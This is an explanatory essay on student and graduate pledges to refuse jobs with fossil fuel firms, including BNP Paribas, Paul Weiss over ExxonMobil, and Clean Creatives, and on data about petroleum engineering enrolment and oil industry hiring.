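On 30 April 2022, eight young engineers announced at AgroParisTech's graduation ceremony that they were giving up the "destructive" jobs for which the school had trained them, and called on their classmates to "desert" too. Meyer (2024), in *Ecological awakening at the grandes écoles*, credits them with setting off a series of critical graduation speeches that year. They spoke in front of their families and on video, so they would find it harder to change their minds quietly than someone who had signed an online petition. However, they named no change that would bring them back, so an employer who watched the video would have learned only that these eight people were unavailable.

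Students at École Polytechnique opposed a research centre for the oil company Total beside their campus. The school's board approved the centre in June 2020, on a planned business park (École polytechnique, 2020). In the parliamentary question *Implantation d'un site Total au sein de l'École polytechnique*, the MP Sacha Houlié wrote that nearly 400 people would work there and complained about the very low rent. Hundreds of students voted against the centre. After the protest, the site moved by 700 feet, the New York Times reported in early 2021 in *At Elite French Universities, Students Demand Environmental Action*. Total said the centre's sole purpose was research on low-carbon energy.

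The company, by then renamed TotalEnergies, gave up the building on 28 January 2022. TotalEnergies (2022) explained that construction was far behind schedule and that legal proceedings would take years to resolve. It did not mention recruitment or the students. École polytechnique (2022) expressed regret the same day and confirmed that all its partnerships with the company would continue. The opponents, who were not only students, had stopped the building, but the company still moved its researchers to a laboratory in the same science cluster that year, as planned.

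*Polytechnique, une école d'État sous emprise*, a report by the Observatoire des multinationales, a group that monitors large companies, found that TotalEnergies had a representative on École polytechnique's board in 2025 and was paying €3.8 million for a research and teaching chair in energy. When an open letter urged the school in April 2024 to stop working with certain companies, École polytechnique (2024) refused, saying that those companies also contributed to the energy transition and to French and European sovereignty.

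Students and unions have continued to oppose TotalEnergies elsewhere. Louis Fidel, a student activist at HEC, led a boycott campaign over the company's planned oil pipeline through Uganda and Tanzania. He said the aim was to make the company plan its exit from oil (Citroën, 2025, *Are the most talented individuals the ones who take action?*). In June 2026 the energy workers' union SUD Énergie 34 demanded that the University of Montpellier cancel a partnership with TotalEnergies on its master's degree in energy. The union said in *TotalEnergies hors de l'université publique !* (2026) that people who work in energy were welcome to teach there, but that it objected to the influence of a multinational. TotalEnergies can still find many young staff, with more than 2,000 people a year joining it in France on work-study schemes, according to its *The Executive Committee Experience*.

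### The pledge against BNP Paribas

In autumn 2023, more than 1,240 French students announced in an open letter that they would not work for the bank BNP Paribas as long as it financed the development of fossil fuels. *La Baleine* (2023), the magazine of Les Amis de la Terre (Friends of the Earth France), publicised the figure and called BNP the most polluting bank in the country. Law students and advertising workers have made similar promises about firms with fossil fuel clients.

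The promise bound each BNP signer at once, however few classmates joined, and would lapse if the bank met the demand. A conditional pledge, by contrast, binds people only once a stated number of others have signed or a stated event has occurred.

BNP's director of engagement, Antoine Sire, replied that the bank had already turned the page on fossil fuels. Still unsatisfied, 47 of the students submitted written questions to the bank's annual meeting in May 2024. Les Amis de la Terre published them as *Questions écrites soumises à l'assemblée générale 2024 de BNP Paribas* (2024). The students wanted BNP to refuse new financial services to companies that were still opening oil and gas projects, as it already did with coal. They also asked for a list of the bank's partnerships with schools and the chairs and student events it funded. All 47 gave their names and places of study. A quarter were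 at CentraleSupélec, and none was at a business school.

The board answered the questions over several pages in BNP Paribas' *Questions écrites posées par Madame Emilie Cocco* (2024). It said that it shared the students' concern but could not accept the main demand, because no energy company had ruled out new oil and gas projects altogether and BNP would have had to drop almost the entire industry, including companies whose wind and solar farms it wanted to finance. It added that the bank no longer financed new oil and gas fields directly, and that its share of syndicated loans to the large oil and gas companies had fallen from between 2% and 3% in the years up to 2020 to 0.3% in 2023.

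BNP gave totals for its presence in schools but no lists. It had relations with more than 350 institutions in France, supported 13 academic chairs and took part in over 600 events in 2023, about 290 of them careers forums. It said the sums involved were confidential. It described these activities as ordinary recruitment and didn't say whether it had lost any applicants because of the pledge.

The pledge probably had little to do with the cuts in lending. BNP had committed to its main shift away from oil and gas production in January 2023, months before the students wrote. In January 2024, soon after their letter, it raised its 2030 target for low-carbon energy from 80% to at least 90% of its financing of energy production. That could be a response to public criticism, including the students', but the bank was already moving that way and environmental groups were pressing it too. BNP Paribas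 (2026) reports that its financing of gas production and refining was 64% lower by 2026 than in September 2022, but the bank declined to make new commitments on gas infrastructure because of geopolitical uncertainty, and the students' central demand remains unmet.

### How the pledges differ

| Pledge | Employer named | Signatures public | Anyone checks | Demand the employer could meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
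| Graduation Pledge, 1987 | None | Shown by ribbons at some ceremonies | No known checks | None |
| MIT, 2021 | A defined industry, with examples | No known list or count | No known checks | None, short of leaving the industry |
| French manifesto, 2018 | None | Yes, with the signer's institution | Organisers questioned companies, not signers | Only a general one, to put ecology first |
| BNP Paribas, 2023 | One bank | Announced publicly, and 47 signed the later questions by name | No known checks | Yes, to stop serving companies that open new oil and gas projects |

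A pledge is easier to keep, and a breach easier to see, when it says exactly which employers it covers. A signer of the MIT pledge knows that a job at Shell would break it. But a signer of the manifesto who joins Shell's solar business can argue that he has kept his word, and nobody could prove him wrong. The drawback of a narrow pledge is that it leaves out similar employers, so somebody who refuses to work for BNP may go to another bank that lends to the same oil companies.

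Public signatures would help only if somebody checked where the signatories went to work. Pour un réveil écologique has an online list of signatories, and many graduates publish their employers on LinkedIn, so a volunteer could check a sample of a few hundred names in a week or two. No campaign seems to have done this. Organisers may not want to police young people's careers, and doing so would put off some signers. But without a check, they can't tell a company how many of its potential recruits have gone elsewhere.

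The demand matters most if the aim is to change what an employer does. The students made a specific demand of BNP, and the bank responded. It had little reason to agree, though, because they were asking it to give up nearly all its oil and gas clients in exchange for about 1,240 possible recruits, many of whom probably had no plans to work in a bank. Providing a full list of its school partnerships would have been a much smaller concession. If the students had made their refusal depend on that alone, they might have succeeded, but the gain would have been small.

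### Would the signers have applied?

Critics say that pledges mostly attract people who would never have taken the jobs. The best evidence comes from the survey by Delozière and colleagues, which collected 2,405 complete replies from signers of the French manifesto between July and October 2019. 86% said they were ready to give up a job with an employer that harmed the environment, and 45% said they were completely ready. But only 22% of those who were completely ready wanted to work for a large company, compared with 40% of those who were merely ready and 43% of those who were not ready. The completely ready signers preferred charities and the state.

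The organisers had recruited elite students because they assumed that companies would find them hard to replace. Oil companies have more trouble replacing engineers than sociologists, but only 42% of signers at the engineering schools that students enter after two years of preparatory classes were completely ready to refuse a polluting employer, compared with 55% of signers studying humanities, social sciences, economics or law at university. The engineering students were also more confident of finding work.

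The survey only partly supports the criticism. About 10% of respondents were completely ready to refuse a polluter and also wanted to work for a large company, and another 16% were ready and wanted the same. So roughly a quarter said they would withhold labour that a large employer might otherwise have had. That share is probably too high for the signers as a whole, since only about one in ten responded and those who did were presumably more committed. Respondents were also describing their intentions before anyone had offered them a job.

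It is also hard to know why the most determined signers avoided large companies. If they did so because of the climate, environmental concern had already turned some recruits away from these companies, although the manifesto may have had no further effect. If they had always wanted to work for a charity, the companies lost nobody. In 21 interviews with environmentally active students and recent graduates for *Des élites scolaires face à l'enjeu écologique*, Franchon (2023) found several who had always wanted to do so. One of them, Lauriane, had wanted to work for a charity before she took any interest in the environment, and chose the business school ESSEC for its teaching on social enterprise.

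Franchon also cites the annual surveys of the grandes écoles, in which the share of graduates joining large companies had been fairly stable since 2018. In 2021, 29% of engineering graduates and 34% of management graduates joined companies with more than 5,000 staff. This is evidence against a mass desertion, but it is a poor measure of a boycott, because a graduate who turned down TotalEnergies for the railways would still count as joining a large company.

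A pledge could still matter to an undecided student. Someone who has told friends that she will not work for an oil company may feel bound by that promise three years later, when a recruiter offers her twice her current pay. The manifesto's organisers hoped to help students stick to their convictions in this way. This is plausible, but nobody has followed signers for long enough to find out whether it happens.

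### Public standing as the aim

Defenders of pledges can answer that they were meant to make a public statement, not to stop companies from filling posts. The students at MIT wrote that they wanted to "send a powerful message", and French signers who hoped to work for large companies mostly saw the manifesto as a way to be heard. On this view, a company such as Shell suffers if the public learns that thousands of the country's most promising graduates are ashamed to work for it, even if those graduates would never have applied.

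But a refusal sends a stronger message if the company wanted to hire the graduate. Benoit Halgand, a student at École Polytechnique, told the New York Times that companies were doing everything they could to recruit people like him, and that a refusal "scares them". The press took an interest in the manifesto largely because the students who wrote it came from schools whose graduates run French companies. If most signers were going to become teachers and civil servants anyway, a personnel director has less to fear.

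Companies' reactions suggest that they care what students think of them, up to a point. Jean-Claude Legrand, head of human resources at the cosmetics company L'Oréal, said that it welcomed the push for environmental change and now put more emphasis on it. He said no dialogue was possible when students went further and questioned whether its products were useful at all. A company can also improve its standing without changing much else. The 47 students complained that BNP was using young people's worries about the climate in its advertising and as a reason to work there.

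The French students got clearer results from their own schools than from employers. Within about a year of the manifesto, École Polytechnique had a compulsory three-day seminar on climate change for new students, and other schools had begun to revise their courses. In October 2022 the higher education minister adopted the goal of teaching all students about environmental problems, and Pour un réveil écologique followed with ten measures for universities. The manifesto was one of several pressures, along with open letters and climate marches. Students probably had more success with schools because a school has to deal with its students for years, while an employer that loses an applicant can interview someone else.

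Signing may even help a graduate's career. Victor, an engineering student and activist whom Franchon interviewed, applied for two internships during the pandemic and got both, while his friends were struggling to find one. He put this down partly to the good image of his activism. Fidel, the HEC activist, likewise thinks recruiters prefer candidates who challenge the status quo.

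## Law and advertising students who refused firms with fossil fuel clients

If BNP Paribas had met the French students' demand, it would have lost nearly all its oil and gas clients. In January 2020, American law students made a much smaller demand of Paul, Weiss, Rifkind, Wharton & Garrison, a large New York law firm usually called Paul Weiss. They refused to work there until the firm stopped representing one client, ExxonMobil.

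A law firm or an advertising agency can drop an oil client and keep its other clients, whereas an oil company that gave up oil would have to become a different business. Both also depend more on their recruits than an oil company does, since an oil company still owns its oilfields if it hires weak graduates. A law firm has little to sell except its lawyers' skill. Elite American firms compete for students from a few top law schools, and the organisers saw that competition as their leverage, according to Sludge's *Not Just Exxon* (2020).

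Many firms had oil clients, but Paul Weiss also had a liberal reputation and did a lot of free work for good causes. The legal news site Above the Law thought this made it one of the firms most likely to give in to students from top schools (*Harvard Law School Students Protest Paul Weiss Recruiting Event*, 2020).

Harvard students also had a recent success to copy. In 2018 a group of them called for a boycott of Kirkland & Ellis, which they described as the largest recruiter at the law school, according to the ABA Journal. Kirkland's contracts made employees take workplace disputes to private arbitration instead of court. That November the firm stopped requiring its associates (salaried lawyers who are not partners) to sign such agreements, according to Kurilla in *Harvard Law School Students Campaign for Law Firm Paul Weiss to Drop Representation of ExxonMobil*. The timing suggests the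 boycott had some effect. But Kirkland only had to change its own contracts, and the clause affected every recruit, including those with no interest in politics.

### The campaign against Paul Weiss

The first protest took place at a restaurant in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the law firm Paul Weiss was hosting more than 100 first-year Harvard students. When a partner, Kannon Shanmugam, began to speak, about 30 students unfurled a banner reading "#DropExxon" and sang over him, Grist reported. A month earlier, the firm had won a case for Exxon against New York's attorney general, who had accused the company of misleading investors about climate change and sought $1.6 billion in damages.

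About 40 protesters disrupted Paul Weiss's reception at Yale in February, and others did the same at New York University and Michigan. Students also pledged not to work for the firm, or even interview for its summer jobs, until it stopped representing Exxon, ALM reported. At Stanford, more than 75 students signed the pledge in one day, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Law students protest firm for representing ExxonMobil* (2020). In October 2020, students delivered a letter with over 600 signatures to the firm's Manhattan headquarters (Cueto, 2020, *600 Law Students Boycott Paul Weiss For Repping Exxon*).

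Paul Weiss had just over 1,000 lawyers at the time, so the 600 signers were probably several times the number of students it hired in a year. Nobody has published how many of them would otherwise have applied. Aaron Regunberg, who led the Harvard protest, told Grist that many students arrive hoping to do public interest law and end up in corporate firms. If he is right, the pledge could have reached students who would otherwise have ended up at Paul Weiss. But signers could still join another corporate firm with oil clients.

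The firm made no concession. It said in a statement that it was "committed to free speech and debate" and to representing its clients zealously. Its chairman, Brad Karp, defended its work for Exxon by pointing to the victory in New York. Dropping Exxon would also have been awkward inside the firm, because Ted Wells, who jointly led its litigation department, had brought the company in as a client when he joined in 2000.

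Six years later, in February 2026, Exxon moved most of the work to a smaller firm. Hueston Hennigan replaced Paul Weiss as Exxon's lead counsel in American climate litigation and took over the defence in more than 30 lawsuits, according to the Daily Journal's *ExxonMobil taps Hueston Hennigan to lead climate litigation defense* (2026). Three people familiar with the decision told Bloomberg Government that Exxon wanted to cut costs and have lawyers who were more engaged at trial, and *Exxon Drops Paul Weiss, Shifts Climate Suits Defense Work* (2026) does not report that any of them mentioned the students.

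Paul Weiss kept some of its work for Exxon, including a climate case in Massachusetts and others in Texas. In May 2026 the firm celebrated a jury's verdict for Exxon on its website, in *Dan Toal Discusses ExxonMobil Victory in Rare Securities Class Action Trial* (2026). It had also become a leading adviser to Chevron, and handled that company's $53 billion purchase of the oil producer Hess in 2025.

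### Whether every client deserves a lawyer

Critics of the campaign say everyone is entitled to a lawyer, however unpopular they are. If students punish a firm for its clients, other firms may hesitate to defend anyone the public dislikes.

The students replied that they did not want to leave Exxon without a lawyer. Tim Hirschel-Burns, a Yale student, told the Yale Daily News (2020) that Paul Weiss "has a choice of clients" and that its "elite legal firepower" tipped the balance further towards polluters. American courts must provide a lawyer for a poor defendant who faces prison, but these lawsuits were civil, and no firm has a duty to defend a rich company against a claim for damages. Events in 2026 supported the students. When Paul Weiss withdrew from climate cases in four states, lawyers from other firms were already working on them, as Clark reported in *Longtime Exxon lawyers retreat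 from oil company's climate cases* (2026).

This reply also shows the campaign's main weakness, which is that losing Paul Weiss does Exxon little harm if it can easily find another good firm. The students could answer that a replacement would be less skilled or more expensive, but Exxon changed firms in 2026 partly to save money.

The right to a lawyer is a weaker defence of law firms' other work for oil companies, such as arranging mergers or lobbying Congress, because nobody is on trial. The students soon began counting that work too.

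### Law Students for Climate Accountability

After the protests, students at Yale investigated dozens of other firms and founded Law Students for Climate Accountability. The group's first scorecard, published in 2020, graded the Vault 100, a list of the most prestigious American law firms, from A to F. Between 2015 and 2019, these firms worked on 286 cases that the group judged harmful to the climate and 27 that it judged helpful, according to *Big Law Overwhelmingly Supports Big Carbon* (Johnson, 2020). Paul Weiss worked on as many of the harmful cases as 62 of the other firms combined.

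The group grades a firm separately on litigation, deals and lobbying, and the worst of the three becomes its overall grade, so a firm can't make up for work on a gas pipeline by advising on a wind farm. In one early edition, a firm failed if it had eight harmful cases, more than $20 billion of fossil fuel deals or more than $2 million in lobbying fees, according to the ABA Journal's *88 of 100 top law firms 'undertook work that worsened climate change'*. Because these limits are fixed, a large firm may exceed them even if oil and gas make up a small share of its work.

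Two of the founders, Stern and Bustos, wrote in *Climate Accountability and the Moral Logic of Stigma* that the scorecard was meant to inform recruits and clients and to "weaponize public condemnation". They accepted that a few more students refusing to work at Paul Weiss might not bring down Exxon.

The group's next boycott targeted Gibson Dunn, which had helped Chevron avoid paying a $9.5 billion judgment over pollution in Ecuador. Chevron denies responsibility for the pollution. Hirschel-Burns told The Intercept (2021) that he was shocked to learn how the two companies had pursued Steven Donziger, the lawyer who won the judgment. In April 2021, 87 student organisations signed an open letter to Gibson Dunn. The firm did not reply, according to The National Jurist's *Boycotts, discrimination, and political strife*. That December, the group launched a pledge not to work there, as Hussain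 reported in *#DoneWithDunn* (2021).

Neither Gibson Dunn nor Paul Weiss seems to have changed course. In the 2026 scorecard, they were two of the three firms with the most harmful litigation, according to Above the Law's *Biglaw's Climate Scorecard Is Out* (2026). The Vault 100 firms worked on $819 billion of fossil fuel deals in 2025, the most in any of the five years covered. That total depends heavily on how many large mergers oil companies make, so it is a poor measure of whether law firms have become more reluctant to take fossil fuel work. The firms also did a record amount of renewable energy work that year, according to Clark's *Big Law continues to fail on climate work, students say* (2026).

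The grades give little sign of a steady improvement either.

| Scorecard | Firms with an A | Firms with an F |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4 | 26 |
| 2024 | 7 | 42 |
| 2025 | 14 | 38 |

The group has changed its scoring, so these figures are only roughly comparable. In 2024 it offered an A+ to any firm that promised to take no new fossil fuel work and to end its existing work by 2025. Above the Law's *Biglaw Firms Ranked On How Much Their Work Contributes To Climate Change* (2024) reported that no firm had an A+, which implies that none of the 100 had made the promise. Foley Hoag earned the first A+ in 2026, a few weeks before Ropes & Gray (2026) announced in June that it was one of nine firms with an A.

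Some firms do think recruits care about the grades. Wilson Sonsini (2024) put its A on its careers website. But the firm did no work that benefited the fossil fuel industry, so it had also received an A in the early edition that failed firms for eight harmful cases. The grade helped it advertise a choice of clients it had already made.

The scorecard may also reach students too late. Firms used to interview on campus after the scorecard came out in spring, but many now recruit earlier. Above the Law suggested that this lets firms sign up students who have not had time to find out what the job involves.

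### Clean Creatives

In advertising and public relations, a campaign called Clean Creatives asks agencies and individuals to turn down fossil fuel clients. Students who sign its pledge promise to "decline any future contracts with fossil fuel companies, trade associations, or front groups." According to the pledge page, students also refuse to work for agencies that support these companies, but the promise itself doesn't go that far. A signer could join an agency that works for Shell and ask to be kept off the Shell account, and the agency would lose nobody. In return for signing, students get a badge for their profiles and news of jobs with other clients.

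By September 2026, over 1,650 agencies and 4,600 individuals had joined the campaign, according to Clean Creatives (2026), which doesn't appear to publish a separate figure for students. The campaign's annual list of agencies with oil and gas clients, *F-list 2026*, names 802 agencies with 1,321 contracts, 108 more contracts than the year before. In *Advertising Contracts with Big Oil Hit Record High as Profits Soar* (Ormesher, 2026), campaigners said agencies were "nowhere close" to giving up these clients.

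The rise may be partly due to better research. The campaign's director, Duncan Meisel, told Marketing Brew that a 7% increase in North American contracts in 2025 was "noise", because his researchers can count only the work that people mention online (*Agencies are quietly quitting fossil-fuel contracts*, 2025).

The largest advertising groups could apparently afford to drop their fossil fuel clients. The campaign estimated in 2025 that these clients provided 0.68% of revenue at WPP, 0.55% at Omnicom and Interpublic combined, and 0.38% at Havas, according to MediaPost's *F-List Uncovers Record Number of Ad/PR Contracts With Fossil Fuel Clients*. Yet all of these groups still had fossil fuel clients in 2026. A contract that hardly matters to WPP may provide most of the income of the subsidiary that holds it, which would give the people who run that subsidiary a strong reason to keep it.

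Agencies that signed seem to have had little to lose. In a survey of signers cited in The Drum's *1,000 ad agencies sign Clean Creatives' pledge to divest from fossil fuels* (2024), 37% said the pledge had improved relations with their existing clients, and none reported harm. An agency that had given up a large oil account would probably have reported some. Some agencies see a benefit in recruitment. The head of GALE, then the largest agency to have signed, said the pledge had helped to attract "like-minded clients and talent".

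Meisel's best example of an agency dropping a client is the public relations firm Edelman, which stopped working for Exxon. He credited people "posting adamantly on the internet" and did not mention graduates. Edelman kept working for Shell, and in 2025 an estimated 5.64% of its revenue still came from fossil fuel companies, the highest share of any agency the campaign assessed.

After Havas took Shell's business, four of its agencies lost their B Corp status as a result, a certificate for companies that meet certain social and environmental standards. Meisel said that a fair number of clients left too. The campaign nevertheless found 22 fossil fuel contracts at Havas in 2026, up from 18 a year earlier. Clients and the certifying body could withdraw something the agencies already had, whereas a student can only withhold work she might have done later.

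### When lawyers did leave Paul Weiss

No law firm or advertising agency is known to have dropped a fossil fuel client because recruits refused to join it. Paul Weiss did, however, lose lawyers after promising free legal work in March 2025 to the Trump administration, which had been threatening the firm. *Prominent Appellate Partner Joins Paul Weiss Litigation Exodus for Davis Polk* (2026), published by Above the Law, attributes a series of departures by the firm's litigators to that agreement. Some students also turned away from firms that had made such deals. *Student Amicus Brief Signals Recruitment Troubles for Firms Making Deals With Trump* (2025) reports that at Georgetown, where students could bid for only 20 interviews, one organiser heard classmates ask why they should use a bid on a firm that looked unstable.

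Those students had their careers to think about as well as their principles. Joining the Exxon boycott meant giving up a good job for the climate, while avoiding an unstable firm might leave a student better off. A boycott probably spreads more easily when the employer also looks like a bad place to start a career.

Exxon kept its lawyers after the departures. Shanmugam, the partner whom the Harvard students had interrupted, moved to the firm Davis Polk in 2026. That July he wrote to the Supreme Court from there as Exxon's lawyer in a climate case (Shanmugam, 2026). If Paul Weiss had given in to the students in 2020, Exxon might have followed its preferred lawyers to another firm.

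## What happened to oil and gas hiring

Campaigners and many people in the oil industry agree that young people are turning away from the industry. In August 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported a worsening "talent drought" at companies with record profits. *Big Oil's Talent Crisis* (Novik, 2023) reported that students were worried about climate change and whether the jobs would last. A boycott would hurt these companies most if they really are short of graduates.

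### The fall in petroleum engineering degrees

The longest record covers American degrees in petroleum engineering. Lloyd Heinze, a professor at Texas Tech University, has surveyed the departments since 1992, and the Society of Petroleum Engineers publishes his results in its magazine, JPT.

Universities in the survey awarded a record 2,615 bachelor's degrees in petroleum engineering in 2017 but only 894 in 2022, according to JPT's *US Petroleum Engineering Graduation Rates Keep Falling*. In late 2023, Heinze expected about 660 graduates in 2024 and 572 in 2025, the latter 78% below the 2017 peak, according to JPT's *More Students Going Into Petroleum Engineering Programs*. Jennifer Miskimins, head of petroleum engineering at the Colorado School of Mines, expected about 600 in 2025.

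These forecasts can be badly wrong. JPT reported that in 2019 Heinze projected 400 degrees for 2022, less than half the real number. His figure for 2024 was probably closer. According to Data USA's *Petroleum Engineering*, public universities awarded 685 degrees in the subject that year, but that total includes master's degrees and doctorates.

The number of new students has begun to recover. Hart Energy reported that first-year enrolment at 22 universities worldwide rose from 535 in 2022 to 745 in 2024. The University of Texas at Austin took in 120 first-year students in 2024, its largest class in ten years. It awarded only 70 bachelor's degrees in 2024–25 (UT Austin, 2025), so its graduating classes should grow towards the end of the decade.

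### How much the oil price explains

Heinze and his co-authors found that enrolment and degrees follow oil and gas prices with a lag of about two and a half years. Teenagers hear from older students whether there are jobs, choose a subject, and then need four or five years to finish it. Students halfway through a degree rarely switch. Enrolment therefore peaked at 11,474 in autumn 2014, when prices were already crashing, according to JPT (2018). Many of those students graduated into an industry that was cutting jobs.

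The table sets each graduating class beside the oil market at the time when a student on a four-year course would have started.

| Class | Bachelor's degrees | Oil market when the class started |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 2,615 | 2013, about $100 a barrel |
| 2022 | 894 | 2018, partly recovered from the crash |
| 2023 | 655 (forecast) | 2019, partly recovered from the crash |
| 2024 | About 660 (forecast) | 2020, pandemic collapse |
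| 2025 | 572 (forecast) | 2021, about $70 by September |

The lag also fits the recent low point. First-year numbers were lowest in autumn 2022, about two and a half years after the pandemic cut demand for oil, and had risen by autumn 2024, about two and a half years after the price returned to $100. But Heinze also found that first-year and second-year enrolment rises quickly when the job market improves. If so, the 2022 intake should already have started to grow, and something other than the price may have held it back.

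Climate stigma is one possible explanation for the decline in graduates. Its effect would show most clearly in years when oil prices rose and enrolment did not. Novik pointed to the period from 2016 to 2021, when the price of Brent crude, the international benchmark, nearly doubled while the number of graduates more than halved. But most 2016 graduates had chosen the subject when oil cost about $100 a barrel, and most 2021 graduates had chosen it after the crash, so the figures would look the same if students cared only about money.

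The 2022 intake is better evidence, because oil was expensive again and most final-year students had jobs before they graduated. Even so, $100 bought only about as much as $80 had in 2014, and companies were paying their shareholders instead of drilling more wells. Mohan Kelkar, who chaired the petroleum engineering school at the University of Tulsa, thought higher prices would do little for enrolment, partly because investment was low. His other reason, given in Rassenfoss's *History Matching of Petroleum Engineering Graduation Rates*, was that high school students hear "over and over again" that fossil fuels have no future. He was too pessimistic, since first-year numbers then rose by 39% in two years, which professors credited to good job prospects. However, 745 first-year students is less than a quarter of the 3,206 who started in 2015, and stigma may have kept the recovery small.

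Petroleum engineering had a similar slump long before most students had heard of global warming. Degrees peaked at 1,529 in 1983, then fell for years. Tom Blasingame, a professor at Texas A&M University, fitted a bell curve to the number of degrees between 1970 and 2000. When he moved the curve forward 33 years and raised its peak, it matched the recent rise and fall almost exactly. This suggests that an oil boom and bust is enough to cause such a collapse, even without climate campaigns. But the curve does not reliably predict future numbers. The same method failed for 1940 to 1970, and Blasingame thought degrees might level out at about 250 a year, less than half the number forecast for 2025. If stigma had made this slump worse than the one in the 1980s, the real number should have been below his curve rather than above it.

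Other subjects that involve working underground have lost students too. Miskimins said in an August 2024 talk, reported in JPT's *From Classroom to Oil Patch*, that geology and geophysics had the same problem and that mining was "in worse shape than we are". She thought young people see anything below ground as old and dirty. Mining companies depend less on the oil price than oil companies do, so mining's decline suggests a wider dislike of extractive work, though not necessarily because of the climate. Geology is a poor comparison because oil companies hire many geologists. American geoscience enrolment fell by 30% from its peak in 2015, just after the oil crash, according to the Jackson School of Geosciences' *Jackson School's Enrollment at an All-Time High*.

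Comparing countries is more useful, since they all face roughly the same oil price. In Britain, undergraduate enrolment in petroleum engineering fell by 86% between 2014 and 2021. In America, where politicians and the public are more divided over climate change, it had fallen by about 75% by 2023. Programmes at Kuwait University and Saudi Arabia's King Fahd University grew, and by early 2023 they were the two largest in Heinze's survey. Stigma could explain some of this difference, but so could job prospects, because the North Sea's reserves are running down while Saudi Arabia and Kuwait still have vast ones. Since enrolment fell by similar amounts in Britain and America, local attitudes probably weren't the main cause in either country.

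### What people in the industry say about its reputation

People who teach and recruit petroleum engineers nevertheless describe a stigma. Miskimins said even her third- and fourth-year students had friends who questioned their choice of subject. "There's a lot of peer pressure out there," she said, and many departments now teach students how to defend their degree in conversation. Darian Kane-Stolz, a young BP engineer, told Novik she sometimes prepared talking points before a night out in case somebody attacked the industry.

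These people joined anyway. Those who stayed away are harder to find and often give a different reason. In 2019 Energy Voice reported that only one of 28 students finishing an earth sciences course at Oxford was going into oil and gas. Robert Paver, who planned to become a management consultant instead, said people were worried there would be fewer jobs, especially in geology. Mads Huuse, a professor of geophysics at Manchester, thought environmental concerns were the overriding reason. The number of British graduates going into oil and gas exploration kept falling for a while after crude prices started to recover, which is consistent with both explanations.

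Students may mention climate change because they fear being laid off or because they think the work is wrong. A company can win over those worried about their jobs with better prospects or higher pay, but those with a moral objection may refuse any offer. Campaigners appeal to both groups when they call oil a dead-end career as well as a harmful one. The career argument may lose its force when companies start hiring, as seems to have happened after 2022. Miskimins told Hart Energy that students who had heard that oil and gas were going away were "realizing that this is not the case".

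Oil and gas employers rarely mention stigma when they explain why they cannot find staff. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas surveys oil and gas executives in Texas and parts of the neighbouring states every quarter. In June 2018, 47% of companies that provide services to oil producers reported trouble hiring, compared with 18% of producers (Dallas Fed, 2018). In September 2021, 51% of service companies reported trouble hiring in the past quarter (Dallas Fed, 2021). Of the 23 executives who explained why, 70% cited a lack of qualified applicants, 39% said workers wanted more pay and 17% said applicants had failed or refused drug tests. Others blamed unemployment benefits, vaccination rules, a preference for working from home and people who did not want to work.

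None of these published answers mentions the climate. The executives may not have known whether it put people off, because people who never apply don't explain why, though they could account for part of a "lack of qualified applicants". Service companies also employ many drivers and rig workers, so their hiring troubles are weak evidence about graduates. An executive at one oil producer did write that the industry was "rapidly becoming unwanted", but was complaining about government policy and explaining why the firm would invest cautiously.

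### Fewer graduates, but fewer jobs

A fall in the number of petroleum engineers would harm companies only if it left them unable to hire enough. BP told Energy Voice in 2019 that it had no difficulty attracting graduate applicants. In early 2023, when American classes were shrinking and oil was expensive, Heinze found it "spooky" that companies were not complaining. In earlier booms, they had called universities asking for more graduates.

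There were some signs of a shortage. More than 90% of Texas Tech's final-year students had jobs by graduation in 2023, and students elsewhere were getting several offers. Some companies told Miskimins that they had missed their hiring goals. She later estimated from government forecasts that America would have about 1,200 openings a year for petroleum engineers, twice the number of graduates. But employers can also fill those openings with people who graduated earlier or who don't have a petroleum degree.

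Companies have filled much of the gap with other engineers. At Penn State, the head of department noticed that oil company recruiters seemed more interested in mechanical and chemical engineers than in his own students. Miskimins says the largest companies can "train/mold them into whatever they need". Smaller independent producers depend more on petroleum engineers because they lack large training programmes and want people who can start work at once. A boycott by petroleum engineers would therefore do the least harm to companies like Shell and ExxonMobil, which the campaigns name most often. It would have to spread to mechanical and chemical engineering to deprive those companies of engineers, and classes in those fields are much larger and their students have many other careers in mind.

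In 2025 the large companies also began to cut thousands of jobs. ConocoPhillips planned to cut up to a quarter of its workforce, or 3,250 jobs, according to Argus' *US oil industry braces for more job cuts amid downturn* (2025). Chevron planned to cut 15% to 20% of its workforce, or up to about 8,000 jobs, mostly by the end of 2026, according to Axios' *Chevron to cut workforce by up to 20%* (2025). ExxonMobil announced 2,000 job cuts, Oil & Gas Watch reported. Reuters' *Global energy layoffs deepen in 2025 as crude prices weaken* (2025) attributed the industry-wide cuts to cheaper oil and a wave of mergers. In December 2025, 23% of the executives surveyed by the Dallas Fed (2025) expected to employ fewer people a year later, 20% expected to employ more, and the rest expected no change.

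Prices rose after war with Iran began in late February 2026, but American companies did not resume hiring in large numbers. In a Financial Times column, Smyth (2026) calculated that the industry had lost about 13,000 American jobs since January 2025, while crude oil production had grown by about 4%. ExxonMobil and Chevron together made $26.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026. In Texas, producers and their contractors added 4,100 jobs in May, according to World Oil's *Texas upstream employment rises by 4,100 jobs in May, TIPRO says* (2026), but by September the state still had 4,400 fewer of these jobs than a year earlier. It had 118,000 fewer than in 2014, although production was at record levels, according to KTRH's *Texas Oil and Gas Exploration Jobs Are Seeing a Decline* (2026).

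Better technology accounts for much of this. An analyst quoted by Smyth said that producing the same amount of oil and gas now takes less than half as many workers as it did at the start of the shale boom, about 15 years ago. Over that period ExxonMobil's global workforce shrank by about 24,000, to 58,000. Some companies have also moved engineering work to India, where a boycott on American or British campuses has no direct effect.

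Layoffs don't rule out a shortage of particular skills, since a company can dismiss accountants after a merger and still need reservoir engineers. Writing in *Energizing Tomorrow* in early 2026, Miskimins still expected too few engineers to enter the industry, because people who joined in the boom before 1990 are retiring and many who joined in the latest boom left when companies cut jobs. The 2025 cuts could make this worse by deterring the next group of students, though a shortage caused that way would be largely the companies' own doing.

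### What students said they would choose

*Environmental Stewardship and Employment Choices in Energy*, by Buttorff, Kennedy and colleagues at the University of Houston, tested directly whether students would avoid an oil company. In March and April 2022, 1,068 students completed an online survey in which they chose five times between two invented job offers. The researchers randomly varied the industry, the starting salary and the company's record on environmental, social and governance (ESG) standards.

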